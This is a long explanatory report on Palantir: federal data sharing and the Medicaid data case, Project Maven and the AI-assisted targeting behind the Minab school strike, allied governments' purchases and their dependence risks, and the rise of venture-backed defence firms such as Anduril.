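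### Was Palantir building a central database?

By 2025 several federal agencies used Palantir's software, and critics feared that the government would connect the agencies' records. In March Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified data, saying that separate databases allowed waste and fraud. On 30 May The New York Times reported that the administration had expanded the government's use of Palantir's technology and that at least four agencies had adopted its Foundry software. The newspaper said this could make it easy to combine information on Americans. It also reported that Palantir was in talks with the Social Security Administration and the Internal Revenue Service.

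Palantir called the article "blatantly untrue" and said it never collected data to unlawfully surveil Americans. It repeated its usual argument that it only processes data its customers control. Earlier that month, 13 former employees had published an open letter accusing the company's leaders of abandoning its founding principles and helping to normalise authoritarianism. The signatories knew Palantir's culture well, but their letter mainly criticised the company on moral grounds and is not evidence that a central database existed.

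Palantir denied building a single database of its own, but the newspaper's main concern was that the government could connect many databases using the same software. Separate contracts with a health agency and a tax agency don't give either access to the other's records. But if both already use Foundry, connecting their records becomes easier, and Trump's order gave officials a reason to do it. The law governing each set of records still determines whether the agencies may share it.

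In June 2025 ten Democratic members of Congress, led by Ron Wyden and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, wrote to Karp asking about Palantir's contracts and a possible database of tax records. As members of the minority, they could not force Palantir to answer, and Congress had not passed a specific restriction like the one it once imposed on Total Information Awareness.

The Medicaid lawsuit has produced firmer evidence. In January 2026, health officials gave ICE more data than Chhabria had allowed. One file covered millions of people, including some in the country lawfully. Another covered refugees in Minnesota and included US citizens. After the government admitted this, Chhabria paused the sharing in late May. Health officials then sent ICE the larger file again by mistake. ICE searched its systems and found that half a dozen of its staff still had the January copy.

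ICE had also given that file to Palantir, according to court papers filed in July and described in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026). When asked how it had made sure that contractors deleted the data, the government replied that ICE had shared the file in a Microsoft Teams chat and had since deleted it from the chat. A partly redacted transcript appears to show ICE staff asking Palantir to delete its copy. Palantir did not immediately say whether it had. The access controls and logs in Palantir's software don't cover files sent in a chat.

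The episode shows that health records on millions of people, including lawful residents, reached Palantir without a legal basis. It doesn't prove that Palantir was building a central database, since ICE said it had not used the mistakenly sent file for law enforcement. In a separate case, court filings allege that ICE used its Palantir-built case-management system to assemble files on people who observed its operations, according to Tang. ICE bought the system for investigating crimes.

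### Lawful removal and the use of health records

The government's case for sharing data is strongest when the purpose is narrow. Human traffickers and people who commit benefit fraud often leave evidence with several agencies, and an investigator who can search it all at once may find in hours what used to take weeks to find. Congress has also made it ICE's job to remove people who have no right to stay. An accurate address could help officers find the person they want without stopping others in the same neighbourhood.

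Critics object that people gave much of this information for another purpose. Someone who gave a hospital their address to get treatment did not expect immigration officers to use it. The states told Chhabria that each new violation made it harder to assure patients that their health records were private. Patients who doubt those assurances, including parents whose children are citizens, may avoid treatment. The states' filing did not count how many people had done so, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

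Chhabria's original order tried to separate these claims by giving ICE a few details about one group of people and denying it everyone else's records. That compromise depends on officials being able to tell the groups apart and delete what they should not have. An ICE official told the court that the agency could not easily guarantee it had found every version of the file. Chhabria had warned in April that if the government could not be careful enough with the data, "then it can't use the information". The Justice Department was nevertheless asking for data on more categories of immigrants, potentially including everyone without permanent status.

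## Project Maven, from Google's withdrawal to Palantir's platform

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone video. Google was one of the first companies to work on the project and withdrew after its staff protested. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the Pentagon for finding and choosing targets, grew out of that project. An old record in the system can contribute to a strike on the wrong building, much as an old address in ICE's app can send officers to the wrong home.

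### Labelling objects in drone video

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and some of it went unwatched. To illustrate the problem, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by a commercial satellite company's technology chief that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

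On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, signed the memo that founded Project Maven, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). He thought the Pentagon had to adopt AI much faster to stay ahead of its rivals. The team's first task was to develop software to sort through drone video (Breaking Defense, 2017). It started with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

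Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, told a Department of Defense reporter that it would begin with 38 classes of objects, chosen mainly for the fight against Islamic State. The project used computer vision. People label the objects in many images, and a program adjusts itself until its labels mostly agree with theirs. The program then draws a box around anything in new video that looks like, say, a truck. An analyst can check the boxes instead of watching hours of empty road.

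The Bulletin reported that units were soon using the software against Islamic State and that intelligence staff praised it strongly. The software was in use unusually quickly for a Pentagon programme, but praise from early users is weak evidence of how often its labels were right.

### The protest at Google

Google helped the Pentagon use TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, to recognise objects in the video. After journalists revealed the work in March 2018, the company said the software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses".

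Many of its employees did not accept this. In April more than 3,000 of them signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They wanted Google to cancel the project, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. By May the letter had about 4,000 signatures, and about a dozen employees had resigned.

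On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles, which were narrower than the policy staff had asked for. Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but it would go on working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

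Google dropped both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. In its new principles, Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law, but no longer ruled out weapons. The next year it agreed to supply its technology on the Pentagon's classified networks.

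Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argued in *Algorithmic Warfare* (Tadjdeh, 2019) that the dispute might have been milder if the Pentagon and Silicon Valley had known how to talk to each other. Better communication might have reassured employees who thought Google was building an autonomous weapon. But the protesters' main worry, that the technology would end up helping the military to kill people, proved correct. Google's description fitted the project's first task, labelling video, but Cukor had written papers on connecting intelligence with military operations and wanted AI to help do this. Within a few years the project had moved on to choosing targets for artillery.

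### How Palantir took over

Palantir took over Google's contract, according to Toh and Mullins. Microsoft, Amazon and the computer vision company Clarifai also worked on the project. The protest led Google to withdraw, but the Pentagon found other suppliers.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Probasco, a former naval officer and Pentagon speechwriter, interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise. At least 21 software and AI companies took part in the project, and interviewees put the number as high as 70. The contractor ECS Federal hired these companies and dropped them when it found better ones. Palantir began as one of these subcontractors and became a main contractor alongside ECS once it supplied most of the screens and tools that soldiers used.

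The main customer was the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice. It tested the software in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with troops firing live rounds at practice targets. Every 90 days the companies delivered a new version, soldiers tried it, and the team set new goals. Sometimes two companies competed on the same task.

Project Maven avoided several obstacles that usually keep start-ups out of defence work. Officials set goals instead of a long list of requirements, and about 70 per cent of the money came through a broad call for research proposals. The Pentagon's inspector general, often a critic of its purchasing, found that officials had managed the early contracts properly (DoD Inspector General (2022)).

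But the arrangement favoured companies that could afford to take risks. Some worked before they had a signed contract, and others lost money on the project. Probasco took this as a sign that they cared about more than profit. Working on these terms may also have been a sensible investment for a company like Palantir, which was used to paying for its own pilots. A small start-up could not have done so for long.

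### From an image to a strike

The Maven Smart System now goes well beyond labelling video, putting information from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into it in 2024, according to *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Users see different data depending on their clearance, as in Palantir's other products.

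Public demonstrations and the Georgetown study describe the process in general terms:

| Stage | What the software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Computer vision marks possible targets in images | Whether each label is right |
| Check | Shows other data about the same place, including the position of friendly forces | Whether it is a lawful military target, and how important it is |
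| Plan | Ranks the available aircraft or other weapons by, for example, distance, time and fuel | Which weapon to use, if any |
| Strike | Passes the request up the chain of command, then collects images of the damage | Whether to approve the strike, and afterwards whether it worked |

Maven later added large language models, which let an officer ask a question in ordinary language instead of searching several sources. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that the models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop possible courses of action. Until 2026, Maven used Anthropic's Claude, connected through Palantir's AIP.

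The most important human decisions come at the second and fourth stages. A computer-vision program may correctly label a building, but the building's appearance may not show who uses it. Officers depend on intelligence records for that information, and the records may be years old. A wrong record can lead to an unlawful strike even if every later stage works correctly.

### Contracts and ownership

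In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract for the system, worth up to $480 million. Only a limited number of people had used the prototype until then. The contract was meant to extend it to thousands of users at the Joint Staff and five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion, saying it expected more demand.

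On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record, with its own line in the Pentagon's budget plan, by the end of September. He also told them to move all contracts for the system into the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Public sources do not make clear whether they finished on time.

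The Pentagon had already asked Congress for $2.3 billion for fiscal year 2027, but this was for both the Maven Smart System and another system, the Joint Fires Network.

Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that becoming a programme of record gave Palantir's system about as permanent a place as a programme can have in the Pentagon. Probasco told DefenseScoop in *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that the new status would push the armed services to organise training and maintenance. But she thought Maven had grown quickly because it had so little structure, and worried that the formal process would now slow it down.

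The Pentagon's AI chief said that by September Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems the military had used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its units in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO has its own version (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*), and Poland signed a contract for Maven in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

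The number of Maven users is uncertain. CSIS estimated about 80,000 in 2026 by extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025, using Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for much of its development. Toh and Mullins object that the Pentagon is renting technology it cannot fully inspect or control. According to the encyclopaedia article *Project Maven*, Cukor's rule was that the supplier kept its platform and the customer owned whatever was configured on top of it. The government therefore owns the parts written specially for Maven, but it would have to rebuild them to work on another company's platform, which adds to vendor lock-in.

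Less is public about the data Maven uses. Palantir says its customers control their own data, and much of Maven's data comes from the military's own sensors. But the platform also holds information from data brokers and the open web. Buyers do not normally own the broker records they pay to access, and the military may have to stop using them when a subscription ends.

### What the performance figures measure

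The best-known evidence for Maven comes from Probasco's study. She reported that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people choosing targets, had matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000 people, widely considered the most efficient in US military history.

If this is roughly right, a commander could do the same work with far fewer people, even if the software accounted for only a small part of the saving. The claim also fits users' accounts. Cukor recalled that before such systems, staff spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and only 3 per cent analysing it.

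But Probasco did not say how the two teams' performance had been measured or give figures for their speed or accuracy. The 2,000 people may have done jobs that the corps's 20 left to others. Satellites, networks and weapons had also improved in the 20 years between the two, so some of the gain would have come without Maven. The corps achieved its result in exercises, where nobody had to decide whether a family was living next to the target. The comparison suggests that a small team can process targets quickly with the software, but it doesn't show whether the team chose the right ones.

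Two years later, CSIS quoted the figure from Probasco's study as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, so the CSIS citation adds no independent evidence.

Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cited. In bad weather or poor visibility, the software's rate fell below 30 per cent.

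At these rates, analysts would correctly identify 84 of 100 military vehicles and the software 60. Analysts who check only what the software has marked can remove its false labels, but of the 40 vehicles it failed to identify, they will see only those it marked as something else. The software may still be worth using because it can search places that no analyst has time to look at. Its accuracy has probably improved since 2024, though CSIS gave no new figures to support its statement that performance had improved dramatically.

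Soldiers in Probasco's study seem to have understood these limits. When they noticed that an algorithm was doing worse because the weather had changed, they worked with its developers to improve it. In other cases they switched algorithms off. That is a good sign for human control, but the soldiers were in an exercise and had time to notice the problems.

The claims for language models have the least support. An anonymous official told Manson that the models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Neither figure came with an explanation of what the official was comparing.

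### Iraq, Syria and the war with Iran

The US military has used Maven in real strikes since at least February 2024. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February. Moore said people checked the results at every step. She also said software that recommended an order of attack or the best weapon had often done worse than people in an exercise.

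The system had a much larger part in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. CSIS reported that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what would have been possible before. That total is evidence of heavy use, but the number of strikes in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready and how long planners have been preparing.

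On that first day two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 people killed, including 123 children, though other counts are higher. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Two officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that the US military's preliminary finding was also that American forces had hit the school.

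An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck. Four months later, the military had published no findings. Members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Egypt Independent reported that, according to the lawmakers, the general in charge of the inquiry had submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held on to it. By 23 October, the Pentagon had not published the report or announced a date for its release.

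Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from anonymous sources. They agree that the military was using old information. The building had once been part of an Iranian naval base. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets because the systems were not connected. Three sources told CNN that officers, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) noted that these warnings appeared in the platform the Pentagon used to develop targets.

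The sources disagree more about Maven's role. Semafor's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information showed a school, but reviewers with an outdated record had little reason to compare the images. Bloomberg's sources thought the software had also contributed. They said Maven had put the site on its list of recommended targets and that some staff at Central Command trusted its recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, had not assessed the site.

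These accounts can both be true. The wrong record existed before Maven recommended the site, and nobody has reported that the software ordered the attack. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets either, although it worked with Maven to identify points of interest. But if officers saw the school on a list of recommendations, they may have assumed that somebody had already checked it. Blaming only AI or only humans overlooks that the error passed through both.

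Officers might have struck the school even without Maven, since the old record would have been just as wrong in a paper file. The unpublished inquiry could help settle this if it shows who reviewed the site, for how long and what the software displayed.

### Does faster mean more careful?

Supporters of Maven argue that it can make targeting both faster and more careful. When Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the system in March 2026, he pointed out that people who stare at a screen all day get tired and miss things. Staff used to copy information between eight or nine systems by hand, which took time and could introduce mistakes. An officer who no longer has to do that can spend longer working out who is inside a building.

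CSIS went further and wrote that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Whether it does so depends on whether commanders use the time it saves to check each target or to hit more of them.

Army leaders have told Probasco they hope Maven will eventually let a unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets it chooses and those it rejects. If a team of 20 shared that work equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That may be long enough to confirm that an object in an empty field is a tank, but it is unlikely to be long enough to find out that a naval building has become a school.

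Planners can do much of the checking beforehand, and a fixed site like the one in Minab doesn't need a decision within seconds. The need for speed is therefore a weaker excuse for the failure there. The military had years to update the record, and it chose the day the war began. Speed matters more once a war has started and officers have to deal with moving targets.

Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike. Ukrainian companies have tested automatic targeting in a war where both sides hide their equipment. One company said the technology picked up fewer than half the targets because the rest were camouflaged.

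A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war in Iran, despite what people might conclude from Stanley's demonstration. The official was more concerned about what Maven might become. A system that suggests targets for people to review is different from one that commanders use to run their attacks. In Stanley's demonstration, a user went from a detection to ordering a strike in a few clicks, which suggests that the two uses are already close.

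After the strike on the school, Central Command tightened its procedures and began to use AI more widely to check its intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software could well have helped in Minab by comparing old and new satellite images and flagging the new walls. But if CNN's sources are right, officers had already ignored warnings about old intelligence. More warnings will help only if officers cannot approve a strike until somebody has dealt with them.

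## Palantir and allied governments

A foreign government that buys Palantir's software faces the same risks of lock-in and misuse as an American agency, but it also depends on a company that must obey American law. If Washington orders Palantir to hand over data or stop serving a customer, an ally cannot overrule the order. Allied governments have responded to this risk very differently, and in much of the public debate people have confused it with concern about how their own police and officials use the data.

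### Britain: from a £1 contract to defence

Palantir began working with Britain's National Health Service (NHS) in March 2020, when the NHS in England urgently needed to know how many beds, ventilators and staff its hospitals had. Palantir supplied its Foundry software for an initial period for £1. That December NHS England gave the company a two-year contract worth about £23 million, without an open competition. As with the free pilots Palantir had run for American agencies, the NHS was already relying on the software by the time it had to pay a substantial price.

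The news site openDemocracy sued over the December contract, and the government promised in 2021 to consult the public before extending Palantir's work beyond the pandemic. In November 2023, this time after a competition, NHS England chose a group led by Palantir to supply its Federated Data Platform. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years. Hospitals use the platform for tasks such as scheduling operations and planning when patients can go home. Palantir may process the data only on the NHS's instructions.

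Despite the national contract, fewer than a quarter of England's hospital trusts were active users of the platform in late 2024. NHS England counted 72 trusts as live by May 2025. Some local health bodies said their existing tools were as good or better. The doctors' union also objected to Palantir itself because of its work for immigration enforcement and armed forces. Even if the software is secure, patients who distrust the company may refuse to let the NHS share their records.

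The Ministry of Defence signed a three-year agreement with Palantir for about £75 million in 2022. In September 2025 the two announced a partnership in which Palantir planned to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, while the ministry would look for work for the company worth up to £750 million over five years. The ministry then awarded Palantir a £240.6 million contract without competition. It had a practical reason to stay with a product its staff already used, but because the investment and the purchases were announced together, it is hard to tell how much ministers wanted the software and how much they wanted the jobs.

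Palantir had more trouble with London's Metropolitan Police. The force's proposed contract was blocked in May 2026, starting a dispute that lasted until October. The force needs the mayor's office to approve large purchases, a check that a ministry buying for itself does not face.

### Germany's ruling on police data

Police in Hesse, the German state that includes Frankfurt, began using Palantir's Gotham in 2017 under the name hessenDATA. A 2018 state law explicitly allowed them to analyse data automatically. Hamburg passed a similar law but had not yet used it when a civil liberties group, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, organised constitutional complaints against both laws. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the complaints on 16 February 2023.

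The case concerned the right to informational self-determination, which the court had recognised in a 1983 ruling on a national census. In principle, this right lets people decide who may use their personal data and for what purpose. Like Solove, the court treated combining records as a separate interference with privacy that needs its own justification, even though the police already held most of the data lawfully.

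The court did not ban such software but set a two-step test. The first step is to judge how serious the interference is, which depends on how much data the police may analyse, what kinds, and by what methods. The second is to check whether the law requires a strong enough reason to justify it. If the law allows very broad analysis, the police may use it only to protect especially important interests, such as life, liberty or the security of the state, and only when facts point to a sufficiently specific danger. If the law tightly limits the data and methods, a weaker reason can be enough.

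Suppose police learn that a man has threatened to attack a synagogue and has been buying chemicals that could make a bomb. They could use a broad search to find his contacts, because the facts point to a specific danger to life. If they wanted to search the same records for people who might commit burglaries next year, there would be no specific danger yet, and the records include witnesses and victims as well as suspects. The state could allow that search only with severe limits, such as restricting it to simple comparisons of past burglary reports.

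The laws in Hesse and Hamburg failed the test because they set almost no limits on data or methods, yet let the police analyse data to prevent certain crimes before any specific danger had appeared. The court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately, but let Hesse continue under restrictions until the end of September 2023 so that the state could write a new law.

Hesse did so that summer and kept Palantir. Bavaria passed a law in 2024 for its own Palantir system, VeRA. Baden-Württemberg's police bought the software in 2025, months before the state parliament approved the law they needed to use it. North Rhine-Westphalia uses it too. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte has challenged some of the newer laws because it thinks they are still too broad. The ruling changed the conditions for using such software, whoever supplies it, but did not make these states drop Palantir.

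The judges briefly noted that software from private companies or other states brings a risk that outsiders could secretly manipulate it or get at the data. Bavaria had asked a Fraunhofer research institute to inspect Palantir's source code, and in 2023 the institute reported finding no back doors. This is useful evidence about the version it examined, but a later update could introduce a back door or a fault.

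The German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, were more concerned about who would run such a system. In 2026 their position was that their own staff should run it, not a supplier's. That is awkward for Palantir, which usually relies on its forward-deployed engineers to set up the software. The Bundeswehr could train its own people to do this work, but it could not rely on the system until they were trained.

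### France's departure and Switzerland's refusal

France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, first bought Palantir's software in 2016, after the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris. Officials wanted a French alternative, but none was ready. The service kept renewing the contract, and in December 2025 Palantir announced a three-year renewal. In 2026 France decided to replace the company.

The DGSI now has to move a decade of merged identities and recorded links to another product without losing track of live investigations. France's decision shows that a government can choose to leave Palantir, but how difficult it is to leave will not be clear until the new system is in use.

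In December 2025 the Swiss magazine Republik reported that the country's federal bodies had repeatedly turned Palantir down over several years. A 2024 army staff report had warned that the US government might access sensitive data and that the army might become dependent on Palantir's specialists. Palantir went to court in Zurich to make the magazine publish its reply to the articles and lost, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026). The case concerned the right to reply, so the ruling is not evidence that the army's fears were correct.

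Stankiewicz (2026) wrote in *Dane polskiej armii w amerykańskich rękach?* that Poland's defence ministry was negotiating with Palantir while Germany, France and Switzerland were keeping the company away from sensitive data. The claim about Germany is only partly true, since several of its police forces use Palantir's software.

### NATO, Ukraine and Poland

NATO bought its version of Palantir's Maven Smart System in March 2025, only six months after setting out what it needed. The system is for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that plans and runs NATO's military operations. Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, put the deal at €480 million and said that France and Germany had opted out and that France had built its own system, Arcadia.

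Supporters of Maven often point to Ukraine. Karp met President Volodymyr Zelensky in Kyiv in June 2022, and Ukrainian agencies have since used Palantir's software for targeting, mine clearance and recording evidence of war crimes. In 2023 Karp claimed that Palantir was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said that Ukraine could not have survived without Maven, according to NCZAS.INFO's *Kontrowersyjny ruch resortu Kosiniaka-Kamysza* (2026). Both men had an interest in praising the software, which Karp was selling and Kosiniak-Kamysz had just bought. Ukraine has also developed its own equivalent, as Notes from Poland reported in *Poland signs $300m deal with Palantir for AI-powered battlefield software platform* (2026). This suggests that a country at war can benefit from Palantir without relying on it for everything.

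Poland's purchase took about two years to arrange. Its cyber forces signed a memorandum of cooperation with Palantir in 2024. Kosiniak-Kamysz and Karp signed a letter of intent in October 2025, as PAP reported in *Poland's defence ministry signs letter of intent with American Palantir Technologies INC*. On 27 November 2026 the ministry signed a five-year contract for Maven worth about $300 million. The five years will start only when the cyber forces put the system into service, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland’s deal with Palantir* (2026). This protects Poland from paying for time lost to a slow installation.

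The Polish version will be called Saturn and will run on classified and unclassified networks. Rzeczpospolita, citing a military news service, reported that officials had considered how well it would work with NATO's headquarters. This requirement is sensible for a country on the alliance's eastern border, but it also means that NATO's purchase gave Palantir an advantage with each member that bought later, because rivals had to show that their products could exchange data with Maven.

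Kosiniak-Kamysz said that all the important servers and data would belong exclusively to the Polish armed forces, and that Poland would "hold all the tools and all the keys in our hands". He may have meant encryption keys, which are needed to read protected data, or simply control of the system. The ministry said that the data would stay on Polish military infrastructure and that the supplier would be unable to access it or shut the system down remotely.

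At a march in early November, protesters demanded an independent public audit and a debate in parliament before the ministry signed the contract. Instead, Poland's intelligence services vetted the software, and the office that represents the state in legal matters approved the contract. Their staff could examine secrets that a public audit could not. But they work for the state that wanted the system, and the public has to take their conclusions on trust.

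Kosiniak-Kamysz called the deal much better than Britain's comparable one, but this is impossible to judge from the headline prices because the number of users, the software and the support may all differ. He also said that the ministry had never analysed an agreement more thoroughly and that no European supplier could offer the same capabilities. Karp said at the signing that Poland's enemies shouted loudest against Palantir, which did not address the concerns of critics in Poland who were worried about depending on an American company.

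### Access to data, loss of service and privacy

The arguments in these countries involve three separate worries. The US government might use its legal powers over Palantir to obtain an ally's data. Palantir, or Washington, might withdraw the software when the ally needs it. And the ally's own officials might use the software to intrude on people's privacy. A measure that deals with one of these may do nothing about another:

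| Measure | US access to data | Withdrawal of service | Domestic privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's own servers, with no supplier access | Helps a lot | Helps in the short term | No help |
| Encryption keys held by the government | Helps if the supplier does not run the system | No help | No help |
| Right to keep using the software, with access to its code | No help | Helps if the government has staff who can maintain it | No help |
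| Legal limits on searches, with independent checks | No help | No help | Helps a lot |

Under the CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, US authorities with a valid order can require a company within their jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored abroad. Keeping data in a Warsaw data centre run by Palantir would therefore give Poland limited protection from such orders. So would signing the contract with Palantir's Polish subsidiary, if the American parent could still access the data.

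The Polish ministry's promise of no supplier access matters more than its promise about where the servers are, because Palantir cannot hand over data it cannot reach. Encryption protects stored files from anyone without the key, but the software normally has to decrypt records before it can search them. If the supplier runs the servers, its staff might be able to read the records at that point, even if the customer keeps the key.

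The remaining risk is that the software itself could send data out, either by design or because of a fault. A government can reduce this risk by inspecting the code, testing each update before installing it and blocking connections from the system to outside networks. It can also require the supplier to report or contest any foreign demand for data, but this is weaker protection because an American court can order a company to keep a demand secret.

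Fear of losing service grew in October 2026, when Ukraine reported restrictions on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet. Starshield terminals had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered Ukraine's use of interceptor drones, according to Gray (2026) in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*. Ukraine blamed Washington. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the US military set the limits, while President Trump said he was not responsible. Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, called the disruptions "extremely concerning" and said that neither Palantir nor the US government could switch off NATO's Maven.

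Mosley's claim is plausible because the two products work differently. Starshield depends on satellites that SpaceX operates, so the company can change the service for a terminal anywhere in the world. Palantir's software on NATO's own computers can keep running without contact with Palantir. But even without a "kill switch" to shut the software down suddenly, the US government could still forbid Palantir to send updates or engineers.

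If this happened to Poland, Saturn might work normally the next morning. Six months later, hackers might find a security fault that nobody in Poland could repair, and the software might fail to recognise a new Russian drone. If Saturn also relied on an American language model, it could lose access to the model sooner, since the developer may set its own conditions, as the Pentagon found in its dispute with Anthropic.

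A buyer can prepare for a gradual loss of this kind. The contract can give it the right to keep using the last version it received, and require the supplier to leave a copy of the source code with a third party, who would release it if support stopped. It can also require regular exports of the data, including the merged identities and links, in a form other software can read. The buyer has to train its own engineers too, because code is of little use without people who understand it. Notes from Poland and Warsaw Business Journal reported assurances about Saturn that cover access, control and remote shutdown, but not what would happen if updates stopped.

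Having fewer Palantir engineers work on a system reduces what a foreign government can learn through them, but the customer may wait longer for repairs. For less sensitive data, a reasonable compromise is to let the engineers in under supervision, with temporary permissions and a record of everything they do. For a military system, an ally might prefer slower repairs.

None of these measures protects people from their own government. Police who hold every encryption key can still search for a witness without a good reason. The German court's test addresses that danger by limiting when police may analyse data, and independent inspectors can check whether the police obey those limits. A health service can also let patients refuse some uses of their records. The danger and these safeguards are much the same whichever country the software was written in.

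Buying from a European company would help more with the first two worries. If the company had no business in the United States, American courts would have much less power over it. But it could still raise its prices, go bankrupt or sell itself to an American owner, so a European buyer would need many of the same contract terms.

Wojciech Klicki of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, warned that Poland's deal would also weaken the prospects for European alternatives. He has a point, because suppliers improve such software by working with real users, and each large contract gives Palantir experience that its rivals don't get. Kosiniak-Kamysz could answer that an army facing Russia has to buy what works now. Poland could use Maven while paying for trials of a competitor. That would cost more over the next five years, but without such trials the ministry may still have no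 European product it considers good enough when the contract ends.

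## Anduril and the growth of venture-backed defence companies

Allied governments often buy from Palantir because they see few alternatives. For years it was one of the few start-ups that sold on a large scale to military and intelligence agencies. Investors have since put tens of billions of dollars into companies that hope to do the same, mostly with drones, sensors and the software that controls them. Former Palantir staff helped found the best known, Anduril, in 2017. A share sale in October 2026 valued it at $90 billion.

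Silicon Valley companies now compete to work for the Pentagon. Earlier refusals to do so came mostly from a few very large companies in the 2010s, while start-ups of the time were more often unable to sell to the Pentagon than unwilling. People in the industry nevertheless often describe the growth of venture-backed defence companies as a change of heart across Silicon Valley.

### The Cold War, Snowden and Google

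Silicon Valley's early growth depended heavily on military orders. In 1962 the US government bought nearly every integrated circuit that American companies made, largely for missiles and spacecraft. Chips developed in the Valley went into nuclear missiles, according to an article on the website of the software company C3 AI (2021). Lockheed, which built missiles for submarines at Sunnyvale, was one of the area's largest employers.

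Technology companies came to depend less on the armed forces mainly because their other customers grew faster. By 1968 the government's share of integrated-circuit sales had fallen below 40 per cent, and companies and consumers later bought far more computers than the armed forces did. Then the Cold War ended and defence budgets shrank. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes a 1993 Pentagon dinner, since nicknamed the "Last Supper", for about two dozen executives of leading contractors. William Perry, then the deputy defense secretary, warned them that the department could no longer support so many companies, and a wave of mergers followed.

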